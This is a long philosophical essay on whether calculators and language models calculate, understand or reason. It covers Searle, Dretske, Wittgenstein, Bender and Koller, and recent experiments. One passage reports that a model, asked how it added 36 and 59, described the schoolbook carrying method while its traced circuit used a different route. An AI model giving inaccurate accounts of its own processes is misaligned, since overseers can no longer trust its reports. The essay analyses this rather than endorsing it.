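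William J. Rapaport, a philosopher and computer scientist who commented on the paper at the 1991 meeting, added that people are also limited by their physical make-up. *Why Isn't My Pocket Calculator a Thinking Thing?* (Hauser and Rapaport, 2005) includes his comments, the original essay and Hauser's reply. Rapaport also thought that calculators can do more than their makers tell them to do. On many models, pressing 3, × and then = twice gives 27, and manuals often leave out this way of raising numbers to powers. But this does not show that calculators are autonomous, because a lock that jams also surprises its maker and is not considered autonomous.

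De Prony's workshop is a better example for Hauser's argument. The workers in the bottom group chose neither the sums nor the method, and they had no use for the tables, but they certainly added. Unlike Cal, they could have walked out, but being able to do so is not part of adding.

### Original and derived intentionality

A more serious objection is that Cal's symbols mean nothing to Cal, and so have only derived intentionality, like a road sign's. A thought about the town ahead seems to have *original* or *intrinsic* intentionality, since nobody has to interpret it for it to be about the town. A simple argument suggests that some intentionality must be original. If every sign got its meaning from an interpreter whose understanding was just another sign needing interpretation, the process would never end and nothing would mean anything.

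John Searle, the American philosopher who devised the Chinese room thought experiment, held that calculators have only the derived kind. In 1980 he pointed out that people say an adding machine knows how to add and an automatic door knows when to open, but he took both to be metaphors that prove nothing about machines. He later went further, arguing in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* that a physical process counts as a computation only relative to somebody's interpretation. He claimed that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules matched the program's structure.

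The wall is a poor comparison, because pressing different keys changes a calculator's display in a systematic way and a wall has no comparable inputs. A simple electronic gate supports Searle better, because the circuit alone doesn't determine which function it computes. The gate gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high. If high stands for 1, the gate computes "and", since it gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high stands for 0, the same gate computes "or", since it gives 0 only when both inputs are 0.

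But nothing in a neuron's activity specifies what it means either. If a circuit needs something more than its physical activity to mean anything, so does a brain, and the critic has to say what the brain has. Searle credited the brain's biology without identifying which features of it produce meaning. Hauser suspects the difference Searle has in mind is that our symbols mean something *to us*, in a sense that only we can detect from the inside. In that case the objection is about consciousness again. Dennett replies, more radically, that nothing has original intentionality. On his view, human brains owe their meanings to natural selection much as artefacts owe theirs to designers.

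Hauser had more respect for the version in *Machines and the mental* (1985), an address by the American philosopher Fred Dretske, because it points to a difference that other people can observe. According to Hauser, Dretske thought that computers lack causal connections between signs and the things they signify. Seeing or hearing dogs can cause a person to think about them. A computer may store the information that dogs are animals, but no dog played any part in causing it to do so. On this view, the word "dog" signifies dogs to the person but nothing to the computer.

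Hauser objects that on this account most of the words in Helen Keller's books would have meant nothing to her, or at least much less than they mean to us. Keller, the American author, was deaf and blind, and her books are full of words for things that other people see and hear. The example is weaker than it looks, because Keller could see and hear until she was nineteen months old and, as Rapaport noted, still had touch afterwards. Hauser concedes that *some* causal connections may be needed before any word means anything, and claims only that they can be less direct than Dretske requires. That seems right, but it helps a person with many connections to the world more than it helps Cal. Keller's case has remained in dispute, with Rapaport (2010) defending his account of it against the philosopher Jason Ford in *Yes, She Was!*.

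Hauser's argument is easier to make for numerals than for a word like "dog", because nobody sees or hears a number. Dretske could reasonably ask, at most, that someone who means two by "2" be able to apply it to pairs of things. A person cut off from all outside sensation could still do this by counting breaths or the carries in mental addition. Hauser says that Cal can count key presses and the repetitions of a loop, and that this is enough of a connection.

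Rapaport, who was trying to help Hauser, said that a mere pocket calculator can't count key presses. He suggested that Cal instead links the numerals on its buttons and display to numbers, which are data structures inside it. But he conceded that these structures are arguably just more numerals. A pedometer would have been a better example for Hauser, since its display does depend on how many steps its owner has taken, though it would also have shown how easily a simple device can meet this requirement.

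Dretske had a stronger argument, which the pedometer example doesn't refute. In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), he observed that a soprano can shatter a glass by singing, but the glass would break just the same if her words meant nothing. Likewise, voltages alone produce a calculator's display, which would light up in the same way if nobody had ever used "5" to mean five.

Dretske thought learning makes the difference. When an animal learns, a state of its brain comes to control what it does *because* that state indicated something, for example that food was nearby. What the state means then helps explain the behaviour. Rats pass this test and machines that learn might too, but Cal fails because its designers did all the learning.

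### Wittgenstein's accidental calculator

In notes written during the Second World War and published after his death in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked whether a calculating machine calculates. He imagined that one had come into existence by accident and that an animal walking across it made it produce the answer to 25 × 20. The right numerals appear, but it is strange to say that anyone or anything has worked out a product. Wittgenstein explained that arithmetic would be a game with marks if its signs were not also used "in mufti" (in civilian clothes), as when people count chairs or pay bills with the numerals they use in sums.

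Wittgenstein already had a reason to look beyond the mechanism. Raleigh, in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on Technology and Mental Mechanisms*, traces it to remarks Wittgenstein made in the early 1930s about the pianola, a piano that plays from a punched paper roll. A pianola in bad condition may turn the holes into hisses and bangs. We call this a malfunction only because we already know which notes the roll is supposed to produce, and we can't learn that from the mechanism. According to Raleigh, Wittgenstein applied the same reasoning to whatever mechanism operates in people's heads when they respond to a sentence.

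The American philosopher Saul Kripke later turned this reasoning into a puzzle about addition. He defined a function, "quus", which gives the same result as "plus" when both numbers are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all of their answers fit quus as well as plus, so what makes it true that they were adding? An engineer can check a calculator's design to find out what it is supposed to do, but nobody has a design for a person. The solution Kripke found in Wittgenstein was that other people accept or correct the person's answers.

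Wittgenstein's standard fits the parity demand well. We can check whether someone meets it by observing whether they use numerals to count things, share them out and correct mistakes. The standard also excludes some human performances. A child who can recite the times tables like a nursery rhyme, but can't use them to lay enough plates, is not yet calculating.

It is less clear that the standard excludes Cal, which was built deliberately and whose numerals shopkeepers use every day. If the signs only need a use in *somebody's* life, Cal meets the standard. To exclude it, a follower of Wittgenstein has to require that the calculator itself take part in the practice, for example by using a total to decide whether there are enough chairs. That requirement may be reasonable, but the story of the accidental machine doesn't establish it.

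### Whether these are redefinitions

In his reply to Rapaport, Hauser came close to alleging evasive redefinition. He found Searle and Dretske's denial that calculators add as amazing as Descartes's denial that cats see and want things. In his view, critics of AI resort to such denials to protect their claim that no machine thinks.

Searle, Dretske and Wittgenstein all wrote long after calculating machines had gone on sale, so the dates don't rule out that they redefined terms to exclude machines. Their reasons are better evidence. Dretske wanted to explain how anything physical can mean something, and he had set out much of his theory in a 1981 book about knowledge and perception. The theory allows for meaning in animals and possibly in future machines, so excluding machines is unlikely to have been his only aim.

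Wittgenstein had given up his earlier theory that a sentence represents a fact by sharing its structure, so he needed a new account of meaning for human language, regardless of his views on machines.

Wittgenstein's remarks about *thinking* are more open to suspicion. Nyiri, in *Wittgenstein and the Problem of Machine Consciousness*, quotes his remark in the *Blue Book* that the sentence "A machine thinks" seems somehow nonsensical, as though one had asked whether the number 3 has a colour. Wittgenstein later wrote that we say only of a human being, and what is like one, that it thinks. He was describing how people used the word, though the remark can sound as if it excludes machines by definition, and he added that people also say it of dolls and spirits. Nyiri argues that Wittgenstein's view allows this use to change, because he compared the word to a tool and people can find new uses for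 tools.

Searle also accepted that a machine with the same causal powers as a brain could, in principle, think. But he didn't identify those powers, so nobody can tell whether a machine has them. That makes his standard very hard to use, which is a different fault from changing it.

Nothing suggests that any of the three had ever accepted right answers as sufficient for calculating. The charge of evasive redefinition therefore has no basis, though their theories may still be wrong.

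### Sparky and the need for other abilities

The last objection Hauser considers is that a thinker needs a range of connected abilities, whereas calculating is the only thing Cal does that looks mental. This would exclude Cal but not Keller. Hauser answers by imagining a laptop called Sparky that runs a program to add by exactly Cal's procedure, but can run other programs too. It seems odd to say that Sparky calculates and Cal doesn't when they take the same steps with the same numbers. If other abilities matter, Hauser asks how many, which ones and, above all, why.

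Wittgenstein's remarks suggest that counting plates and checking change bear on whether someone is adding, because these activities are part of what gives numerals their meaning. Enjoying strawberries, Hauser's example of an irrelevant ability, has no such connection. On this account, Sparky's word processor would have no bearing on whether it calculates, and Hauser would be right that either Sparky and Cal both calculate or neither does.

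Hauser also has to explain which procedures count as calculating. People usually add in decimal columns and Cal may not, so Hauser requires only that a person could follow Cal's procedure by hand and would be calculating if they did. This requirement is too weak, because an astronomer can calculate the position of Mars by working through equations step by step, but Mars doesn't calculate its orbit. Hauser could answer that Cal goes through definite steps, whereas Mars isn't following a procedure. He would then have to explain what following a procedure is, which Kripke's puzzle shows is difficult.

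### Rapaport's two senses of thinking

Rapaport says he at first thought Hauser was obviously wrong, but his colleagues convinced him that Hauser was right. In his comments, he tries to do justice to both opinions. He couldn't see how anyone would deny that Cal calculates, since it carries out the steps of arithmetic. He therefore read the objections as attacks on (1), which makes them task denials.

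Rapaport then distinguished two senses of "thinking". In the *minimal* sense, something thinks if it has at least one mental ability. In the *maximal* sense, it must have all or most of them, roughly enough to pass the Turing test. Cal thinks in the minimal sense. Rapaport found this about as exciting as saying that a thermostat has beliefs. Cal doesn't think in the maximal sense, because it has no theory of arithmetic and can't set its own problems or interpret its own answers.

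Rapaport also asked how little a machine could do and still be thinking, and considered four increasingly simple devices. Cal Jr. can add but not subtract, multiply or divide. MiniCal can add only 2 and 3. MicroCal, which he attributes to the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, is a piece of cardboard with "2 + 3 =" on one side and "5" on the other. NanoCal is a piece of paper that reads "2 + 3 = 5". Someone who accepts Hauser's argument should apparently say that MiniCal thinks, but hardly anyone would say that NanoCal does.

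Generality is a more promising way to distinguish Cal from the card than whether a device is static. Rapaport was tempted to separate devices that run programs from static things such as cards and reference books, but a spring that flipped the card over would make MicroCal move without making it any better at arithmetic. An eight-digit adder can handle about 10^16 pairs of numbers, nearly all of which nobody has ever entered, by reusing the same rule in each column, while MiniCal needs only one stored answer. This is a good reason to say that Cal adds and the card doesn't, though it doesn't yet show that Cal thinks.

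Hauser replied that a difference in degree doesn't give a word a different sense. Lake Michigan holds far more water than a glass, but both contain water in the same sense. His cat couldn't pass a Turing test, yet she knows where her food bowl is and often wants to go out. If only maximal thinking counts as thinking as we do, she doesn't think as we do either. He also used one of Searle's own maxims against his opponents: "One does not multiply meanings beyond necessity."

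Hauser is right that Rapaport hasn't shown "thinks" to be ambiguous, but a word with a single meaning can still have a threshold. Someone with one pound and someone with a billion both have money in the same sense, but only the billionaire is rich. "Thinks" may work like "has money", as Hauser assumes, or like "is rich". If it is like "is rich", we again face Armer's problem of where to set the lower bound, and Mary Jane's case shows only that passing a Turing test would be too high a bound.

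The larger gap in Hauser's argument is in (1). He needs it to mean that *whatever* calculates thinks, but the evidence for it comes from people. We agree that a clerk working out a bill is thinking. Hofstadter said that a person may think while playing chess and a machine may play just as well without thinking, and the same could be true of sums. Hauser answers that anything following the same procedure is doing the same thing. But the clerk also knows what the digits stand for. Hauser thinks this knowledge only accompanies calculating, while Dretske thinks it is part of calculating.

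The argument therefore leaves good reason to say that Cal calculates in the ordinary sense of the word, but it doesn't show that calculating in this sense is enough for thought.

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Hauser could take Cal's procedure for granted because engineers had designed it. A language model's procedures come from training, so researchers have to discover them by experiment. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They replaced parts of the network with a more readable approximation made up of *features*, patterns of activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6. They then traced how the features influenced one another and the answer.

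The model used two routes in parallel. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something in the low nineties. The other found the last digit by combining a number ending in 6 with a number ending in 9 to get a sum ending in 5. Together these gave 95. The method works because a rough estimate leaves only one candidate with the right last digit. For instance, if the sum is from 88 to 97, it can only be 95.

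When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the schoolbook method: add 6 and 9 to make 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The circuit they had traced did not use this method. They suggested that the model had learned to explain addition by imitating people's written explanations, and had separately learned to add because that helped it to predict text.

The study has limits. The approximation misses some of what the network does, and Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They also looked at an answer the model gave immediately, but a model that writes out the carrying before it answers may be using the method it describes.

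The last-digit features also became active outside explicit sums, including in tables of astronomical measurements and in academic references, where the model had to work out a date. This is good reason to reject the claim that this model can only repeat sums it has seen. The model does seem to have memorised that 6 and 9 give a final 5, but schoolchildren memorise this too.

Hauser should conclude that the model calculates, since a person could easily add in the same two ways. But he couldn't rely on the argument about Sparky, because the model doesn't add by the schoolbook procedure.

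A critic will probably point to the false explanation and say that something that doesn't know how it got 95 can't have worked it out. The parity demand is most useful here. The psychologists Robert Siegler and Elsbeth Stern reported in 1998 on second-graders solving problems such as 18 + 24 − 24. Most of the children began to answer too quickly to have been adding and subtracting, while still saying that they had done both. They had found the shortcut before they could report it, and nobody would conclude that they weren't thinking. So a wrong account of a method doesn't show that there was no method, though it does show that we shouldn't accept the model's account as evidence of how it adds.

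Rapaport has more reason to be impressed by the model than by Cal, because the model can talk about arithmetic as well as do it. But he asked for mental abilities that connect with one another, and in this example the adding and the explaining are largely separate. He could place the model well above Cal on his scale and still consider the mismatch a shortcoming.

Dretske would be most interested in the fact that training shaped the model. A feature for numbers ending in 6 may have come to influence the answer *because* it responded to such numbers, which is close to the role he gave to learning. But it responded to numerals in text, and he would want to know whether anything connects those numerals to quantities of things, which the addition study doesn't address. A follower of Wittgenstein can accept the tables and references as a first sign that the model uses numerals outside sums, then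 ask whether it ever relies on a total to do something else and corrects that total when the result is wrong. Searle would still deny that the model understands, since in his view no program is enough for understanding, however it arrives at 95.

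## Denying that language models understand or reason

Searle (1980) argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* that a computer could give perfect answers and still understand nothing, so his argument would apply even to a language model that never made a mistake. People who deny that today's models understand often combine a principle like his with predictions about what the models can't do, and several of those predictions have failed.

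### The Chinese room

Searle argued against what he called strong AI, the claims that a computer with the right program literally understands and that its program explains how people understand. His example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate the hamburger, but the program could correctly answer that he hadn't, because its programmers had supplied general information about restaurants.

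Searle then imagined doing the computer's job himself. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room. People outside give him a batch of Chinese writing, then a second batch with rules in English for matching its characters to the first batch by their shapes. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him which characters to hand back. He doesn't know that the people outside call the first batch a script (the background information), the second a story and the third questions, or that they call what he hands back answers.

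After a while he gets so good at following the rules, and the programmers get so good at writing them, that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories in the ordinary way. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English. He is running the program, and a computer running it has nothing he lacks, so he concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding.

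According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Chinese Room Argument*, Searle's argument is against functionalism, especially the version that treats minds as information-processing systems. Its most disputed step is the inference from "Searle doesn't understand Chinese" to "nothing in the room understands Chinese".

### The systems and robot replies

Defenders of the systems reply say that Searle is only one part of what is answering the questions. They argue that the whole system, including the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored characters, understands Chinese. Searle responds by imagining that he memorises all of it and works outdoors. He would then contain the entire system and still understand no Chinese, so he concludes that the system wouldn't either, because it is just a part of him.

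That inference is invalid as it stands, since a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A car's tyres are made of rubber, for example, but the car isn't. Searle has a better argument when he compares the two systems in his head. He says the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. But the systems reply disputes this description of the Chinese system. Searle accuses his opponents of assuming that the system must understand, and they can fairly accuse him of assuming that it doesn't.

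The story also makes the system sound much simpler than it would have to be. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2020, has 175 billion adjustable numbers and needs roughly two arithmetical operations per number to produce one word or piece of a word. At one operation a second, Searle would take about 11,000 years to write the first piece of his first answer. This doesn't refute him, because he would still only be shuffling symbols. But he says it is "quite obvious" that he understands nothing, and it is much less obvious what we should think about a process on that scale.

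The robot reply puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* connects this reply with causal theories of reference, which Dretske's objection to calculators also relied on. Searle points out that anyone who makes this reply has conceded that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives come from the camera, and some of those he hands back move the legs, but he doesn't know this and is still only following rules.

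A brain is arguably in the same position, since it too receives only signals from the eyes and ears. Rapaport argued in "Syntactic Semantics" (1988) that people connect a word with a thing by connecting their internal representations of the two. If so, the connection is a relation among symbols inside one system, and a computer could have it too. Searle answers that brains have causal powers that programs lack, but, as with the calculator, he doesn't identify them.

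### A denial that allows for any performance

Whatever its faults, the argument isn't an evasive redefinition. Searle granted in 1980 that the answers might be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, at a time when Schank's program could only answer questions about simple stories. He also rejected the Turing test as a standard for understanding. A machine that passes it in 2026 has done something he had already allowed for, so denying that it understands doesn't require abandoning a standard he once held.

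The drawback of this consistency is that no performance could count in a machine's favour. Searle says that if a robot behaved like a person over a wide range of situations, we couldn't resist attributing a mind to it until we learned that it was running a program. This is close to inferring that something isn't thinking because we can explain it, which would also rule out thinking in a fully explained brain. Searle can avoid that result because he objects only to explanations in which the formal program is all that matters. But he then needs the Chinese room argument to show that such an explanation excludes understanding, and the robot example adds no further support.

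Searle also considers a form of the parity demand, based on the fact that we judge other people's understanding by their behaviour. He replies that he is asking what we attribute to people, not how we know that they have it. Hauser's argument about consciousness overlooked this distinction, but Searle must still show that the computer lacks what we attribute to people.

Searle himself accused some researchers of redefinition. They had argued that if causal powers matter, engineers would eventually build machines that have them, and that this would be artificial intelligence too. He replied that this trivialises strong AI by redefining it as whatever artificially produces cognition. The original claim was that the right program is enough. His accusation is fair against anyone who made that claim and then retreated to "some machine or other", but not against a researcher who had only ever wanted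 to build a thinking machine.

### The octopus and its predictions

Forty years later, Bender and Koller's *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) argued that a system trained only on linguistic form (text or sounds without anything they refer to) cannot, in principle, learn meaning. This sounds like Searle's claim but is about learning. The paper defines meaning as the relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to convey, and understanding as working out the intent from the expression.

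In their story, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is extremely good at statistics and learns to predict how B will reply to A. One day it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

The octopus gets through small talk easily. When A sends B instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how building it went, the octopus has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, so it sends the sort of praise that B used to send. A may be satisfied, but only because she reads a meaning into the reply. When a bear later attacks her, she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus can't help, and A would discover the deception if she survived.

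Searle had assumed that the Chinese room would give perfect answers, whereas Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. This made their position easier to disprove and more informative. They described specific tests, and the results have since been mixed.

Bender and Koller's prediction about arithmetic failed almost immediately. They asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, to complete "Three plus five equals". Its five attempts included seven, six and ten but never eight, and Bender and Koller suggested that the problem was beyond any pure language model. A few weeks before they presented the paper, OpenAI reported that GPT-3, which it had trained only to predict text, answered all the two-digit addition problems in its test correctly after seeing some examples. Arithmetic may be unusually easy for a learner without senses, for the same reasons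 that numerals were easier than "dog" in the dispute over calculators.

The bear prompt was supposed to be harder. GPT-2's advice included punching the bear with a stick and running to the store. The writer Gwern Branwen gave GPT-3 the same prompts later in 2020 and reported much better answers to both, and a current chatbot will give sensible advice about bears. The octopus had read only two people's letters, though, while these models have read a great deal about bears. Their success shows that it's possible to give useful advice about bears without having met one, as most people who give such advice do.

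Another test was to train a model on Java programs alone and ask it what a new program would output. Bender and Koller called this patently unfair, because the code gives no information about how to run it. They conceded that public code contains tests pairing inputs with outputs, but thought that a developer would have to equip the learner to interpret them. That seems unnecessary. In the 2024 benchmark *CRUXEval*, the text-trained model Code Llama 34B correctly predicted the output of 46 per cent of short Python functions, far more than a system with no information about what code does would.

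No one has yet run the photograph test fairly. Bender and Koller imagined a model that learns from text and from unlabelled photos, with nothing to connect them, and then has to say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Today's chatbots can often answer such questions, but their developers trained them on pictures paired with words, which the test forbids. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues found that as separately trained language and vision models improve, they represent captions and the matching pictures in increasingly similar ways. The similarity was still slight, and it doesn't show that a model could count the jumping dogs without training on paired pictures and words.

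Bender and Koller's remarks on translation are the most relevant to the charge of moving the goalposts. They wrote that if systems trained on separate texts in two languages translated as well as systems trained on translated pairs, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. They then suggested that accurate translation might turn out not to require understanding. This is a task denial, but they made it before machines had met the standard, so they weren't retreating from a standard already met. The test is hard to apply now because web text contains so many translations. Google researchers found more than 30 million translated pairs in the training data of the company's model PaLM.

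The octopus argument's predictions were wrong about arithmetic, apparently wrong about bears, and too pessimistic about code. These failures don't disprove the principle that form alone is insufficient for meaning, but they remove much of the evidence that it makes a practical difference. A defender could also explain away any result by saying the test wasn't "sufficiently sensitive", so anyone who uses that phrase should describe in advance a test that the models will fail.

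### How Bender states the position now

Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) focuses more on the reader. She argues that we make sense of language by using what we believe about the author to work out what they must have been trying to convey, so we have to imagine a mind behind the text. This works well when the author is a person, but a chatbot's fluent output triggers the same habit, and we imagine "a mind that isn't there". She treats the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as more complex relatives of ELIZA that still only manipulate linguistic form.

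Bender hasn't changed her definition of meaning, and A's generous reading of the octopus was already part of the 2020 argument, so it would be unfair to call this an evasive redefinition. But the new emphasis makes the argument harder to test, because readers also imagine a mind when there is one, as when they read a letter from a friend.

The verdict also covers more systems than the 2020 argument did. Bender and Koller limited that argument to systems trained only on form, that is, only to predict strings of text. They allowed that a model might learn some meaning from pictures, records of interaction or examples labelled with the relations between sentences. Developers have since trained chatbots on pictures, on people's ratings of their answers and on whether their programs run. On the 2020 argument's terms, this training goes beyond form, though it may be a poor source of meaning, so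 Bender needs a further reason to conclude that such systems don't understand.

### "It only predicts the next word"

The most common short argument against language models is that they only predict the next word. Bender offers a careful version of it as an alternative hypothesis to claims that models reason. In her version, a model captures the distribution of words and repeatedly outputs likely next ones, and people interpret the result as reasoning.

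In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) think many arguments of this kind commit what they call the *redescription fallacy*. A critic describes a system in low-level terms, such as statistical calculation or next-word prediction, and concludes that it can't have some higher-level ability. By the same reasoning, a piano couldn't produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain couldn't think because it is only neurons firing. Both low-level descriptions are true, but they don't rule out the higher-level ones.

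To make the argument valid, a critic has to add a premise:

(1) The model only predicts the next word.
(2) Nothing that only predicts the next word can understand.
(3) So the model doesn't understand.

Most of the dispute is then about (2). Searle would support it with the Chinese room, and Bender and Koller with the octopus. If either argument works, the reply about next words is sound but adds little, because that argument already establishes (2).

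The word "only" in (1) is also ambiguous. It may apply to the training task, the form of the output or the process that produces the output. The training task does not show what the process is, since a network can get better at a prediction by learning to do something else, such as the addition that gives 95. The form of the output does not show this either, because people also write one word at a time. Once developers have trained a model on human ratings or correct solutions, it no longer simply produces the words most likely to come next in ordinary text.

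A critic could support (2) more modestly by showing what process a particular model uses. Millière and Buckner suggest starting from the hypothesis that a language model is a Blockhead, a system that only retrieves stored answers, and then looking for evidence against that hypothesis. They conclude that models can copy long passages but can also blend patterns into new text.

Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a case in which the critics were right. The model BERT came close to human performance on a test that asked which of two statements fitted an argument. Researchers found that words like "not" helped give away the answer. When they removed these clues from the test, BERT did no better than guessing. This is performance denial with the missing evidence supplied, and it involves no claim about what prediction can do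 in principle.

Experiments have also produced evidence on the other side. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board or giving it the rules. They found that its internal activity encoded which squares were occupied and by which player. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the network's predictions changed to match, so it was predicting the next move by using an internal representation of the board.

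A 2024 experiment by Keyon Vafa and colleagues had a less favourable result. They trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it gave almost perfect directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible roads. When they closed one per cent of the streets, its accuracy fell to 67 per cent. Both networks predicted the next item in a sequence, so that description can't explain why one had a usable model of its world and the other a poor one.

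### "The Illusion of Thinking"

The same dispute broke out over reasoning in June 2025. Developers had begun selling "reasoning models", which produce a long passage of working before they answer. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested several of these models on puzzles that can be made harder without changing the rules. They wanted to avoid standard mathematics tests because the models might have seen the questions in training.

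One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks of different sizes sits on one of three pegs, and the player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the player moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, then moves the *n* − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2^*n* − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

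The other puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging blocks, and getting actors and their agents across a river without leaving any actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is also there. Shojaee and colleagues ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and used a simulator to check every move. They also compared two of the reasoning models with versions that answer without writing out long working first.

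They found three levels of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and used less text. On moderately hard ones, the reasoning models did better. Beyond a size that varied with the model and the puzzle, both kinds' accuracy fell to almost zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point they also wrote less working, even though they were well below their length limit.

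When Shojaee and colleagues put an algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, the models still failed at about the same number of disks as without it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves in the ten-disk puzzle but only four in a river crossing. The researchers thought that examples of larger river crossings were probably scarce on the web, which would suggest that the model relied on familiar solutions.

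Lawsen (2025) replied within days with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, crediting the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. The most damaging objection was that some of the puzzles were impossible. Nobody can get six or more pairs across the river in a boat that holds three, yet the models scored zero for failing to do it. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases from their revised paper, but pointed out that models already failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

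Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of room, or had stopped early to avoid doing so. At about ten tokens (words or pieces of words) a move, the full list of moves for 13 disks needs some 82,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. One model had written that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. But eight disks need only about 2,500 tokens, and Lawsen conceded that the collapse came well before the limit. Shojaee and colleagues added that the first wrong move in the eight-disk puzzle typically came at around move 40, an error that stopping early would not explain.

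Small errors explain more of the collapse. Suppose a model gets each move right 99 per cent of the time. It will complete 31 moves without a mistake about 73 per cent of the time, but 255 moves only about 8 per cent of the time, even though its ability at each step is the same. Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule this out by making one model always choose its most probable next token, and it still collapsed. This removes random choices but not mistakes in the most probable tokens. The failure on the 11-move river crossing is harder to explain by small errors.

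Several models did very well when Lawsen asked for a short program that would solve the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, although there were few trials. This shows that they could produce the method, but not that they could discover it, since many textbooks include such programs.

Shojaee and colleagues refused to allow programs, and cited the Chinese room to argue that someone can use tools without comprehension. This fits poorly with the rest of their paper, because if Searle is right, even a model that wrote out all 1,023 moves perfectly would understand nothing, and the puzzles could never have tested for understanding. Their better argument was that a teacher who asks a student to solve an integral by hand wants to find out what the student can do without software.

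Later experiments have narrowed the dispute. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks, even when allowed to solve it in stages. But the models easily handled solvable river crossings with more than 100 pairs, which are less difficult than they sound because one pair can ferry all the others across in a boat for four. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported solving the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves, without an error. They gave the method to many separate copies of a model, asked each for a single move and used voting to catch mistakes.

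That last result suggests that the models could carry out each step but had trouble sustaining a long sequence. As with de Prony's workshop, we can fairly ask whether to credit the reasoning to the model or to the people who designed the voting. All these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't establish whether or where 2026 models would fail on the same puzzles. They support the claim that some reasoning models were unreliable at long, exact procedures, but not the claim that their reasoning was an illusion. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, although we would expect clear instructions to help them more.

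### Divided experts

Mitchell and Krakauer describe two camps. One holds that language models really understand, though not yet at a human level, and cites their conversation and test results. The other holds that they have learned the form of language without the experience or mental models that give it meaning. For example, a model can use the word "tickle" without ever having felt a tickle.

Mitchell and Krakauer think that human understanding depends on concepts, which are compact models of cause and effect that people can build from little data and use in new situations. They doubted that the language models of 2022 had such concepts. They also asked whether vast numbers of statistical correlations might one day serve the same purpose, and whether it would then make sense to call those correlations "spurious". They were open to calling this a new, non-human form of understanding. That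 could settle the dispute too easily, since a defender who first claimed humanlike understanding and then accepts a new kind has given up part of the original claim.

In a 2022 survey, researchers who work on language processing were asked whether a model trained only on text could, with enough data and computing power, understand language "in some non-trivial sense". Of 480 people, 51 per cent agreed and 49 per cent disagreed. The question was about what is possible in principle, so those who agreed were not saying that any existing model understood language. We also don't know what each of them took "non-trivial" to mean.

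The survey also predates ChatGPT. In a more recent one, for a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 per cent of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. Whether models understand language is a different question, because someone can believe that a model understands English but lacks the breadth of human ability.

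### Philosophers who defend machine cognition

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go much further in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They argue that systems like ChatGPT literally have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions. They start from ordinary observations, such as ChatGPT's ability to answer questions and make suggestions, and then connect these abilities to other mental ones. They argue that answering a question suggests knowing something, knowing it requires believing it, and acting requires intending. They leave consciousness out of the argument.

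This is Hauser's strategy on a larger scale, including his demand for parity. Cappelen and Dever treat false answers and planning failures as the kind of mistakes thinkers make. They also reject what they call the "Just an X" fallacy, which resembles Millière and Buckner's redescription fallacy.

The argument also has the same weak point as Hauser's. ChatGPT certainly answers questions in a thin sense, but answering implies knowledge and intention only in a rich sense. A satnav suggests routes, but hardly anyone concludes that it has intentions. Cappelen and Dever can reply that a satnav has almost none of the other abilities in the network, whereas ChatGPT appears to have many. That is a good reason to take ChatGPT more seriously, but it makes their case depend on the whole pattern of its behaviour instead of the simple observation they began with.

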